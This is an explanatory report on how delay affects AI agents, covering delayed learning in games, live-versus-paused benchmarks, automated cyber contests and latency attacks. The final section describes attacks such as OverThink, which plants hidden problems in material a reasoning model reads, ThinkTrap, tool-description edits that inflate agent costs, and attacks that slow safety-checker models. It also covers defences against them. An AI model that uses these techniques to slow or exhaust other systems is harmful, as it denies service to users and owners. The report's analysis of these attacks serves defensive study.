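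To remain stable, the learners must also react more weakly. The guarantee requires dividing the step size by (m + 1)(m + 2)/2, which is 66 at a delay of ten rounds. This is the same trade-off as between k and d in the single loop, but doubling the delay now requires cutting the step size to roughly a quarter instead of halving the gain.

Some of this penalty came from the method. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) analysed learners that forecast further ahead than the delay alone requires. With a forecast of only the next round, doubling a long delay multiplies the guaranteed settling time by about 32. If the forecast extends further by half the length of the delay, the factor is only a little over four. The longer forecast also permits larger steps. The guaranteed settling times are upper limits for a class of simple zero-sum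 games, and actual learners may settle sooner.

Both results assume that the delay is fixed and known. A language model's computing time varies with its input, so a method for real systems would have to handle unpredictable delays. Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) proposed such an algorithm in *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*. A late result describes an action from several rounds ago, and the player's actions may have changed a lot since then. The algorithm therefore keeps each new action close to several earlier ones, including those whose results have just arrived.

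The measure of performance is regret, which is how much worse a player did than if it had used the best single action throughout. If both players use the algorithm, regret stays below a limit proportional to one plus the largest number of results outstanding at any time, however long the game lasts. Against an arbitrary opponent, the limit is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds plus the total delay. In a game of 10,000 rounds where every result arrives ten rounds late, the two limits are about 11 and 332, leaving out constant factors. No algorithm can improve on either rate in general.

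The gap between the two figures comes from predictability. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) explains that when both players change their strategies only slightly, each can forecast the other well, which lets both keep their changes small. Two competing firms have no particular reason to run the same algorithm, so the weaker guarantee is more realistic.

Low regret also doesn't mean that the players' strategies have settled. The result by Esposito and colleagues implies that the players' average strategies approach the equilibrium, but a player can have a moderate average while swinging between two extremes, one of which could be a market crash. The 2026 theorem by Fujimoto and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it concerns the strategies themselves, although it covers a much narrower set of games. The guarantees that learners approach an equilibrium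 are for zero-sum games or close relatives of them, so they don't apply to the booksellers, who could both have gained by stopping.

### What the equations leave out

None of the simple loops includes a limit on action. Suppose the firm's broker lets the program from the first example trade at most 200 shares a second. With a one-second delay, the holding can then overshoot zero by at most 200 shares, because that is all the program can trade before its information catches up. With this limit, the swings stop growing but never die out. The firm pays to trade on each one, and those costs may be small or ruinous depending on the limit.

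The equations also keep each party's gain constant. A person who sees a price of $23 million changes the rule, as one of the booksellers apparently did. A learned model's gain may vary with the size of the disturbance. If the model barely responds to small price falls but sells heavily after a large one, the market can be stable in every test with small shocks and still be unstable in a crisis. Opponents also adapt. Eisen wrote that he and the people he talked to soon began thinking about how to exploit prices they could predict to five significant digits.

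Most of these models have only one or two parties, whereas a market may have hundreds of programs that track the same price. Suppose a share's price differs between two exchanges and a program trades to close the gap, with a gain of 0.2 per second and a delay of half a second. Its kd is 0.1, far below the limit of 1.57. If 16 such programs respond to the same gap, their combined gain is 3.2 per second and kd is 1.6, so the gap swings back and forth by growing amounts. Crashes among AI traders could begin this way even if each firm had tested its own program alone and found nothing wrong. Differences in delay would usually help by spreading out the trades, but firms that buy the same model and the same connection lose that protection.

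## Contests between AI systems against a running clock

A language model that plays a game well when the game pauses for each answer may play badly when the game keeps running. Researchers measure this effect by giving a model the same tasks in both conditions. In a paused test, the game stops while the model computes, so the score depends only on which actions the model chooses. In a live test, the game continues, so the situation may have changed by the time an action takes effect. The drop from the paused score to the live score measures how much delay harms the model's performance.

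Single-player tests can measure this cost, but they have no rival who might act first. Evidence of a speed race has to come from direct contests, where one side gains when the other is late. The systems below are all learned models, except for a scripted teacher in a shooting game and the machines in an older contest over software flaws.

### Playing alone against the clock

Pan and colleagues compared paused and live play in RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six video games. The models received the game state and a list of legal actions as text. While a model computed, its previous action stayed in force. A score of 100 meant reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake. The main comparison was between GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that took 19 seconds on average to respond, and Jev, a "decision model" that took about half a second. Jev scores the listed actions instead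 of writing out an answer.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (jumping between platforms) | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (running past obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
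| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol outscored Jev in five of the six and led by about 16 points on average. It trailed by 12 when the games ran live, because delay cut its average from 44 points to 2 and Jev's by only about half. Jev's average halved again, to 6.6, when the games ran at twice their normal live speed.

Bird is the exception, where Jev lost nothing. In that game a model picks a whole schedule of wing flaps, which keeps running until the model's next answer arrives. Pan and colleagues suggested that this explains the result but didn't test it.

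A short response time was not enough for a good live score. JevK5, the fastest model, answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.4, while the model with the best score, 16.6, took more than three times as long. Averages can also hide occasional long waits. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its developer promotes for fast responses, usually answered in under a second in Mario, but one answer in twenty took more than 13 seconds. A single wait of that length can lose the game, and an opponent might try to cause one.

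*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in a separate but similarly named test. The test has 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction without exceeding a price limit. The models received a new screenshot every second, and each attempt either succeeded or failed. GPT-6 Astra did best in live play, succeeding on 44% of tasks in its best run and 43% on average over three runs. It succeeded all three times on only 36% of the tasks, and this figure matters more for a trader or a defender who gets one chance.

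Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the clock was paused for them, so a ranking from paused tests would have put them level. In live play, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 24%, while Claude Opus 5 completed 14% at the same setting as in its paused test and averaged 12.7% over three live runs.

### Slow service and long deliberation

A model's live score depends partly on the company that runs the model, since the same model answers sooner on faster or less crowded computers. To remove this influence, Tang and colleagues used a token clock, which advanced the simulated world by one second for every 64 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model generated in its reasoning and answers. Longer reasoning still delayed a model's actions, but a slow server no longer did.

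Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks under this clock, so 40 of the 56 points it lost between paused and live play remained after serving speed was removed as a factor. This split depends on the token rate chosen. With less reasoning, Claude completed 30% at 32 tokens a second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128, and 62% when tokens took no time. A provider that generated tokens faster would therefore recover part of the loss without changing the model.

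The token clock also changed the ranking. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for fast conversation, came third of six models in live play but fifth under the token clock. Fast serving accounted for part of its live result, so its live rank overstated the quality of its decisions.

More reasoning improved all six models in the paused tests, but when time counted, the effect depended on the model. Under the token clock, Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30% when it reasoned more, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%. The best thinking time therefore differs between models as well as between tasks. A model may also fail to stop in time even when it has the relevant information. In Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning included the ten-second limit for moving, but the model checked the coordinates repeatedly and took 12.5 seconds to make its first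 decision.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra sort 2,326 failed live attempts by main cause. It attributed 19% to deliberating too long, 13% to acting when the model should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to losing track of a change on the screen. Timing probably contributed to more than these 41% of failures. Another 21% were unfinished attempts, which include those where the server was too slow. The labels are rough, since Astra was one of the models under test.

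Tang and colleagues compared the AI systems with 27 people recruited online, with five attempting each task. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 32% for the best AI system. People acted about every 0.9 seconds, while the AI systems acted every 3 to 11 seconds. But on the web tasks, people succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-6 Astra.

Tang and colleagues attributed the result on the web tasks to the models' knowledge and how quickly they take in detailed instructions. But the participants could study the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, so slow initial reading can't fully explain the result. In these games, AI systems did not react faster than people, contrary to the common assumption, at least when they were large models working from screenshots.

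### Lateness and worse decisions

In Shin and colleagues' shooting game, the scripted teacher hit 95.5% of its shots when it acted at once and 86.8% when it acted with the same delay as the small model that imitated it. The small model hit 80.0%. Delay therefore accounted for 8.7 points of the 15.5-point gap between the undelayed teacher and the small model, and worse decisions accounted for the other 6.8.

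The small model chose the same action as the teacher in 98.4% of the situations from the teacher's games, but in only 88.8% of those from its own live games. Shin and colleagues think its mistakes and delays led it into positions that its training had not covered. They let the model play live, recorded what the teacher would have done in each position, and retrained the model on those records. When both versions played the same games as before, the original lost 8.6 points to worse decisions and the retrained one lost 4.5. Adding the same number of examples from the teacher's own games didn't help. The retraining could not reduce the loss from lateness because it didn't make the model respond sooner.

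Response times measured in isolation did not predict the small model's performance in live play. The model typically answered in about 2 ms, and the game advanced every 28.6 ms, so most answers should have arrived within one step. The model hit 98.6% of its shots when Shin and colleagues simulated the delay by rounding it to whole steps, but only 83.8% in live play on the same games. Much of the lateness came from the computer running the experiment, which sometimes delayed the program for longer than the model took to compute its answer.

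Acting more often isn't always better. In a scene where the player had to get down a corridor full of enemies, the small model scored 46 points more when it held each action for four extra steps than when it decided at every step. But in the shooting scene, holding each action for two extra steps cut its accuracy by 59 percentage points. A developer would have to find the right pace for each task by testing.

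### Two models in the same contest

Kang and colleagues had language models fight each other in the arcade game Street Fighter. The clearest evidence on speed comes from matches between two copies of the same three-billion-parameter model. One copy stored each parameter in 16 bits and took 349 ms to respond. The other used either 8 bits throughout or a mix of 8 and 4 bits across layers.

| Share of layers at 4 bits | Response time | Matches won against the 16-bit copy |
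|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 ms | 0% |

The first row comes closest to a pure test of speed, because using 8 bits hardly affects a model's answers. The faster copy won 29 of 40 matches, too many to attribute to chance. If both copies used 8 bits, each should win about half. The two sides therefore face the same incentives as in the two-firm speed race. However, the extra speed required almost no sacrifice here, so a race would waste little.

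Performance peaks at 200 ms for two reasons. Lower precision makes the model's decisions worse, and the game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 ms brings no further benefit. Performance clearly collapses beyond the peak, but the peak's exact location is uncertain because the difference between 77.5% and 80% is a single match.

HFTBench is a simulated exchange in which later responses get worse prices. All agents receive the same market data each second. When the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the agents start to compute, and the exchange ranks them by response time, though an agent that comes second can still make a profit.

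Accuracy mattered more under this rule. A model with 14 billion parameters earned 17.2% in a simulated day when it used 16 bits and took 1,302 ms to respond. At 8 bits it took 801 ms and earned 23.1%. With a fifth of its layers at 4 bits it took 713 ms and earned 26.5%, the best result. Its earnings fell to 12.9% with two fifths of its layers at 4 bits, and to zero with three fifths. A model half the size responded in 394 ms at 8 bits, but it made bad trades and lost 12.9%.

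These earnings come from recorded prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares on one day in August 2024, so small differences may be due to chance. For example, the smaller model lost only 7.3% when a few of its layers used 4 bits, although its response time hardly changed. That difference is larger than the gain from 23.1% to 26.5%. The recorded prices also don't move when an agent trades, so HFTBench can reward speed but can't produce a crash.

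*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests strategy as well as reactions. In its benchmark, STAR, two language models command equal armies on a map of hexagons and can see only the enemy units within view. In the turn-based version, a model has unlimited time for each turn. In the real-time version, both sides act whenever they are ready, so a slow model may receive several attacks before it gives its next order. The paper ranks 14 models in the turn-based version and 18 in real time, using a rating that also rewards quick victories and small losses. Nine models appear in both rankings.

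| Model | Turn-based rank (of 14) | Turn-based matches won | Real-time rank (of 18) | Real-time matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 | 100% | 17 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 81% | 4 | 62% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4 | 71% | 1 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 54% | 18 | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 7 | 50% | 13 | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9 | 39% | 7 | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 30% | 12 | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 11 | 23% | 2 | 73% |
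| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13 | 14% | 15 | 34% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts, won every turn-based match but only about a fifth of its real-time ones. The two versions of Qwen3-30B make a fairer comparison because they are the same size. In turn-based matches, the Thinking version's win rate was more than twice that of the Instruct version, which answers without extended reasoning. In real time, the Instruct version did far better. It took 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for the Thinking version, and the extra actions made up for its higher rate of invalid commands (31% against 19%).

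The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues compared text-only models with versions that could see the map. The versions with vision generally made fewer mistakes about distance and position, but they needed time to process images. Qwen3-30B-Instruct took 200 actions per game with vision and 492 without it.

Reasoning doesn't explain the whole real-time ranking. Kimi-K2-Instruct also answers without extended reasoning, yet it finished only two places above its Thinking version. According to Li and colleagues, GLM-4.6 came first partly because its provider ran it on highly optimised computers. The order might have been different with another provider, and Li and colleagues didn't use a token clock, which would have removed this effect. The win rates in the two versions of the contest also come from different sets of opponents. Many of the models are now old, so the reversals matter more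 than which models ranked highest.

Li and colleagues' ranking gives little support to their conclusion that distillation helps in real-time matches because a distilled model keeps most of the original's skill and responds sooner. DeepSeek-R1, the large original, won 52% of its real-time matches, while its two distilled versions won 50% and 36%.

Both groups show that speed can decide a contest between learned models, so owners have a reason to invest in it. How much they would spend, and whether they would stop, depends on the size of the prize and the price of speed. The games had no prize and did not let anyone pay for speed.

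### Planning slowly and acting fast

A developer might combine a slow model that decides well with a fast one that acts in time. Pan and colleagues did this by having the slow model work between games. The fast model, Jev, first played ten practice tasks in each game type under the live clock. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, then examined the failures. It returned to saved positions, tried other actions with the game paused or slowed down, and wrote short instructions for Jev. One instruction for Mario was to release the jump button before jumping again. Another, for Snake, was to keep an escape route open rather than follow food into a dead end.

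Jev tried out the draft instructions at live speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revised them. New instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's average score on ten separate tasks. In the final tests Jev played alone, so the slow model added nothing to its response time.

Two rounds of this raised Jev's live average from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games, at a total cost of about $24. The practice was essential, since the average was only 13.1 when GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions from the records of failed games alone, compared with 19.4 after one round with practice by both models. Jev's live average after two rounds was still below the 28.3 it had reached with its original instructions when the games were paused.

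Pan and colleagues then gave the same instructions to three other models, and all three improved. One of them, StartLux 4B, doubled its average from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four-fifths of this gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed gained only 1.4 points.

This design requires situations that a developer can save and replay. A trading firm could replay past news to rehearse its responses, just as it could prepare responses before a scheduled announcement. But a live market can't be rewound, and an opponent may change tactics after the slow model has written its instructions. None of the six games included such an opponent.

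A second design keeps the slow model running during play. Shin and colleagues describe pairing a reasoning model that needs about 1.5 seconds per response with a reactive model that responds in milliseconds and controls the machine 15 times a second. The reactive model would then act more than 20 times for every new plan, often on a plan that is already out of date. The pair can take account of events that nobody rehearsed, but only after the reasoning model has had time to respond.

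### Attack and repair of software

In software security, the race between attacker and defender usually takes hours or days. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, an input that takes advantage of the flaw. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, check that the program still works, and install the new version. The patch has no effect until it is installed, so its action age includes testing and installation as well as writing.

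Suppose an automated attacker needs 6 hours after a program's release to produce a working exploit. An automated defender writes a patch in 2 hours, but testing and installation take another 10 days. The program is then open to attack for 9 days and 20 hours. Halving the patch-writing time shortens this by one hour, while halving the testing and installation time shortens it by five days.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. In it, machines found, exploited and patched flaws in simplified programs without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report by a finalist in a later DARPA contest, the machines' techniques included fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it fail. Symbolic execution means working out mathematically which inputs lead to a given part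 of the program. The contest predates today's language models, so its results are mainly of historical interest.

According to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), each machine had to protect its own programs, keep them available, and prove weaknesses in its opponents' programs. A referee checked that patched software still responded correctly and had not slowed down. A hasty patch could therefore do more harm than the flaw it removed, especially if no opponent had found that flaw.

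*Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that these machines exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs. It attributes this to the limitations of the underlying techniques and proposes adding human assistance. A faster machine using the same techniques might not have exploited any of the other 67 programs.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used language models and real open-source software. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, reports that seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours in the final and examined 53 projects based on software that critical infrastructure uses. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the teams could not intervene after submitting their systems.

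The final limited both time and money. *ATLANTIS* lists time limits of 6 and 12 hours for the projects. Each team received $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for using language models, so it could spend at most about $2,500 per project on average. The cost of a patch can't be worked out from this figure, because a project could contain more than one flaw or yield no successful patch. The time limits are also maximums, and they exclude the time that the owner of a real system would need to test and install a patch.

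The two contests also rewarded different things. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams scored by finding and patching flaws. To prove a flaw, a team's system had to submit an input that triggered it. Such an input is a step towards an exploit, but the systems did not have to turn these inputs into attacks on one another. The contest therefore tested whether language models can help automate repair under a deadline, but its results don't show whether repair would be faster than an automated attacker.

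Work on repair in 2026 has focused on removing waits between steps. *PatchIsland* coordinates several language-model agents and connects them to a continuous fuzzing process, so that repair can follow discovery without a person passing on each result. It addresses only defense. The Cyber Grand Challenge set automated attack against automated repair, but its results are weak evidence about language models, which can read source code and write patches in ways the older machines could not.

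In some AI Cyber Challenge tasks, a system received a change to a program's code and had to find a flaw that appeared only after the change. Defenders may have an advantage in this kind of search, because a developer can run it before publishing the change, when an outside attacker usually can't see it yet. If the change is a patch, publishing it may shift the advantage to attackers, because it shows where the old flaw was. An automated attacker could use that information against everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch.

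## Experiments on slowing a system with hostile inputs

In live contests, models lose time when they reason at length or when servers are slow. An opponent can also cause delays on purpose, which is called a latency attack. All the systems attacked in the experiments below contain learned models, but in camera and lidar (laser-ranging) systems the attack often slows hand-written code that processes a model's output.

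Experiments usually report how many times longer the target takes, but the harm from a slowdown depends on the target's deadline. Suppose a loop normally takes 200 ms and its action is useless after 500 ms. The loop fails if it is slowed by a factor of more than 2.5. An overnight job that normally translates a batch of documents in ten minutes could run 30 times slower and still finish in five hours.

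The attack may also affect only one step of the loop. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, give a simple formula for this case. If a step takes up a share f of the normal time and the attack makes it A times slower, the whole loop becomes slower by a factor of:

1 + f(A − 1)

The formula assumes that the steps run one after another. If an attacker can slow only one step of the 200 ms loop, using up the margin requires making a 100 ms step take four times as long, or a 10 ms step 31 times as long.

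### Why running time depends on the input

A conventional image classifier does essentially the same arithmetic on every picture of a given size. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, consider such networks hard to slow for this reason. Systems that save time on easy inputs are easier to slow, because attackers can supply inputs that remove the saving.

An object detector for a car's camera proposes many boxes that might contain an object, often several around the same pedestrian. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and discards others that overlap it. If the filter compares every pair, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need about 50 million. An attacker can therefore slow the filter by altering the image so that the detector proposes thousands of false boxes. After filtering, many systems run a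 tracker, which compares the remaining boxes with the objects it is following from earlier frames. If the tracker starts to follow false objects, they add work in later frames too.

Early-exit networks save time by skipping their remaining layers once a provisional prediction is confident enough. An attacker can alter an input to keep confidence low, so that the network runs to the end. Hong and colleagues tested such an attack, DeepSloth, on a network split between a small device, which handled easy images, and a cloud server, which handled the rest. The attack sent at least 96% of images to the cloud. Average latency rose to about 11 ms on both sets of test images, which was 22 times the normal figure for one set and 1.5 times for the other. A system with a 20 ms deadline would still have met it on average in both cases. When the attacker had full access to the network, DeepSloth also reduced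 accuracy by 75% to 99%.

A language model generates one token at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Its running time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of its output, including any reasoning before the answer. At 64 tokens a second, the rate Tang and colleagues used for their token clock, 200 tokens take about three seconds and 20,000 take more than five minutes.

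### Sponge examples

The early experiments on this weakness used translation models that are now old. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave that name to inputs that make a model use extra time and energy. They tested three kinds of attacker: one with full access to the model, one who could only send queries and measure the response, and one with no access who reused inputs made for a different model.

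Attackers with full access to the models used inputs of only 15 characters to make two English–German translators 24 and 26 times slower. An English–French translator became only 3.9 times slower, and a model that judged whether sentences were acceptable English became at most 1.3 times slower. The inputs worked by breaking into many tokens and making the output long. The attack didn't always take much skill, since random characters made the model ten times slower on one language task, compared with 21 times for the optimised inputs.

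Attackers without access to the target system did much worse. On a graphics processor, inputs made for one translator slowed that translator by a factor of 43 but three others by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3. Still, two of those three smaller slowdowns would each have made a 200 ms loop consisting entirely of translation miss the 500 ms deadline.

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its model. They kept the input to 50 characters and searched for strings that took longer and longer to translate. The response time rose from 1 ms to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. The widely quoted factor of 6,000 is the ratio of the slowest response they found to the average for ordinary text. The search started from random text, so there was no correct translation to preserve. The service still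 reported more than 90% confidence in its answers.

This kind of search takes many queries. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that it can take prohibitively long, partly because the target responds more slowly as the attack improves. The method may also be out of date, because Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ThinkTrap* that packing many tokens into a short input doesn't work against the architecture that most current language models use.

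Image classifiers were much harder to attack. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so Shumailov and colleagues made images that produced fewer zeros inside the network. These raised energy use on a simulated chip by only 1% to 3%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found simpler attacks that have a similar effect and take a fraction of the computing time to prepare. Gu and colleagues report that even a uniform image can work, but they also report that a later study failed to reproduce the original results on image classifiers.

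Raptis and Stratigopoulos got a larger effect on spiking neural networks, which compute only when a signal arrives. With full access to three such networks, they increased the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 times while at least 98% of predictions stayed the same. They aimed to drain the battery and tried to keep decision time unchanged so that nobody would notice. An attack can therefore add a lot of computation without slowing the loop.

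Security guides now recognise these attacks as a threat. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists "energy-latency" attacks among eleven main types of attack on AI systems.

### Cameras and lidar

*Phantom Sponges* (2022) describes an attack on YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. A single pattern, added to any image, made the detector propose many false boxes while it still found the real objects. The test added the pattern to the image data, not to anything in front of a camera. According to Gu and colleagues, a follow-up attack increased the time a small YOLO model took to filter boxes by up to 550%.

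Another attack in their survey, Groundswell, shows how hard it can be to slow a detector while keeping its answers correct. Its most aggressive version raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but total latency rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. This missed the 30 ms deadline that Groundswell's developers had chosen, but the detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. With a gentler version, the detector still found 64% of them but took 24 ms, within the deadline.

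SlowTrack targeted the tracker as well as the detector. It made the tracking step 454 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28 times slower. By the formula above, tracking must normally have taken only about 6% of the system's time. In a driving simulator, the car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. In a separate test on a small computer like those in robots, the tracking step became 43 times slower, and a standard tracking score fell from 57 to 1. Wrong information may therefore have contributed as much to the crashes as delay did.

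SlowLiDAR slowed six lidar detection systems by making hard-to-notice changes to the laser data, though Gu and colleagues give no figure for the slowdown. The method estimates how small changes in the data affect running time, which in practice requires detailed knowledge of the target system.

A few attacks have gone beyond purely digital experiments. SlowPerception projected patterns into the scene and reported an average latency of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97% of simulated runs. CP-FREEZER sent hostile messages to a vehicle that combines its own sensor data with data from other vehicles. On a real test vehicle, processing one frame took more than three seconds, over 90 times longer than normal.

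EVADE, an independent re-test, gives reason to doubt the attacks on detectors. It tried four of them on 15 YOLO models. The attacks didn't transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO, so an attacker would have to know exactly which one the target used. EVADE also estimated that if the filter runs on a graphics processor, an attack couldn't produce enough false boxes to push it past a limit of 100 to 500 ms. On an ordinary processor, the filter could take two seconds with an older YOLO version that passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but less than half a second with a newer one that passes on at most 8,000. These estimates cover only the filter, whereas SlowTrack caused most of its delay in the tracker.

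### Reasoning models and agents

Language models can spend far more time on one input than a detector can. All the results in this table except ThinkTrap's come from the survey by Gu and colleagues.

| Attack | Target | What the attacker can do | Largest reported effect | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Reasoning models that read outside material | Publish material that the model reads | 46 times the reasoning | Still correct |
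| ThinkTrap | Language-model services | Send ordinary queries and see the replies | 100 times the response time | Late or missing for other users |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Agents that use outside tools | Edit a tool's text description | 658 times the cost per query | Tasks still succeeded |
| From Shield to Target | Language models that check inputs for safety | Send a prompt or plant a document | 148 times the latency | Other agents had to wait for the same checker |

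OverThink comes closest to the case of a rival who publishes a tangled announcement for a trading agent to read. The attacker hides an unrelated problem in public material, and the model works on it before answering the user's question. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, but the attack works only if the model reads the planted material. The overhead was lower, at most 7.8 times, when the attacker fitted the problem to the surrounding text. Because the answers stay correct, an owner who checks only accuracy would not notice the attack.

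ThinkTrap is an attack on services that many people share. The attacker sees only the length of each reply and uses it to find queries that produce extremely long ones. Li and colleagues produced such replies from commercial services based on GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. To measure the effect on other users, they used their own server, which had 16 AI processors. Five hostile queries a minute increased response times up to 100-fold and cut the server's output to as little as 1% of normal. In some runs the server failed completely. A large commercial provider has far more processors, so five such queries a minute would probably affect it much less.

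The ReasoningBomb paper reports a ratio of 287 for its attack, but Gu and colleagues point out that this compares the length of the output with the length of the attacker's prompt, so it doesn't measure a slowdown. The attack produced six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries did. It still averaged about 18,800 tokens per query, which would take nearly five minutes to generate at 64 tokens a second.

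A small increase in work can also cause a long delay if it fills a queue. Suppose small devices receive 100 images a second and pass the difficult ones to a server that can handle 105 a second on average. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time at the server, in seconds, is one divided by its spare capacity in images per second. If the devices normally pass on 46 images a second, each image spends about 17 ms at the server on average. If an attacker makes nearly all the images look difficult, the server receives about twice as many, and the average time rises to about 200 ms.

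The GateDrain attack altered images so that the device sent 99.9% of them to the server, up from 46.3%, without adding any requests. In calculations for a server near its capacity, the delay exceeded by only the slowest 1% of ordinary requests grew by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on the pattern of arrivals. One version required no knowledge of the model except where the device sent each image, observed at most 31 times per image. Accuracy on the altered images fell from 90.6% to 82.4%.

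### Time-outs and fallbacks

Shumailov and colleagues proposed timing a system on ordinary inputs before it goes into use, then setting a cut-off and returning an error for any input that takes longer. This protects batteries and shared servers well, because no single input can run past the cut-off.

A cutoff on the model's running time protects a deadline less well. Suppose the owner of the 200 ms loop adds a simple fallback rule that takes 50 ms, and so stops the model at 450 ms. The system now always acts by the 500 ms deadline. But an attacker who previously had to slow the model by a factor of 2.5 to make it miss the deadline now needs a factor of only 2.25 to replace its decision with a cruder one. If the fallback is to do nothing, a rival who wanted to stop the system from acting has succeeded.

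With a time-out, the damage depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose a trading agent earns $3 on average when its order arrives on time and loses $5 when the order arrives late. Without a time-out, a successful attack costs the agent's owner $8. If the agent stays out of the market whenever the time-out triggers, the attack costs $3, and if it follows a crude rule that earns $1, the attack costs $2. A rival who earns the $3 when the agent stays out still has a reason to attack.

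Shumailov and colleagues suggested that a self-driving car slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver. This is much safer than driving on with outdated information, but it lets an attacker choose where the car stops.

An experiment with AESOP, an attack on a chain of several models, showed the same problem. According to Gu and colleagues, AESOP's developers added realistic defences, including limits on how much work could wait in a queue. Under attack, the system had to either slow from one input every two seconds to about one every three minutes or discard 96.7% of its data.

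### Limits on computation

A cap on computation works only if it applies before the slow step. Common YOLO software limits the number of objects the detector reports, usually to 300. Lowering this limit to 10 cut the reported objects under attack to between six and eight, but the filter had already run. To protect the filter, the owner has to limit the number of boxes that enter it. In a language model, each token of output takes one step of computation, so a limit on output length also limits generation time.

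The best evidence for caps comes from TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack. It caps how many objects the tracker compares in each frame and removes objects that are probably false. On the same small computer, it reduced the tracking time under attack from 140 ms to 6 ms and the share of missed 50 ms deadlines from 100% to 0.7%. The caps alone reduced the tracking time to 13 ms. But the tracker still followed objects badly during the attack. In a different tracker, the defence failed because a step before the caps took almost 11 seconds. Its developers also didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the caps.

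Caps reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A cap of ten objects may be enough for a single photograph but far too low for a busy street. A limit on reasoning can cut off work on a legitimate hard problem, and may weaken the protection that longer reasoning offers against misleading inputs. In some systems, though, a tighter cap would reduce accuracy very little. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than most translations need. The software that runs the model has to enforce the cap, because the model can fail to follow a prompt instruction to reason briefly.

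### Filtering inputs and fixing the running time

Another defence is to remove the hostile part of an input before the model processes it. EVADE tested ordinary JPEG compression against attackers who had not prepared for it. Compression returned the number of reported objects to normal under three of the four attacks on one YOLO model, but it worked less well on another model. In the GateDrain experiments, attackers who took such filters into account defeated all 12 that the researchers tried. Text is also hard to screen, since ReasoningBomb got past the detectors in its tests more than 98% of the time. A filter adds delay to the loop, and if it is a language model, it can become the target, as in From Shield to Target.

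Using a model that always takes the same time removes the weakness, so the defense doesn't depend on detecting attacks. Some newer object detectors, including YOLOv10, assign one box to each object and so don't need to filter out duplicate boxes. An attack called TrackFlood changed the running time of such detectors by no more than 1%, but the false detections it caused still slowed the tracker. With small changes to the image and one common tracker, the whole system became 1.1 to 1.5 times slower and still met every 33 ms deadline. With changes four times as large and a different tracker, it became up to 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline.

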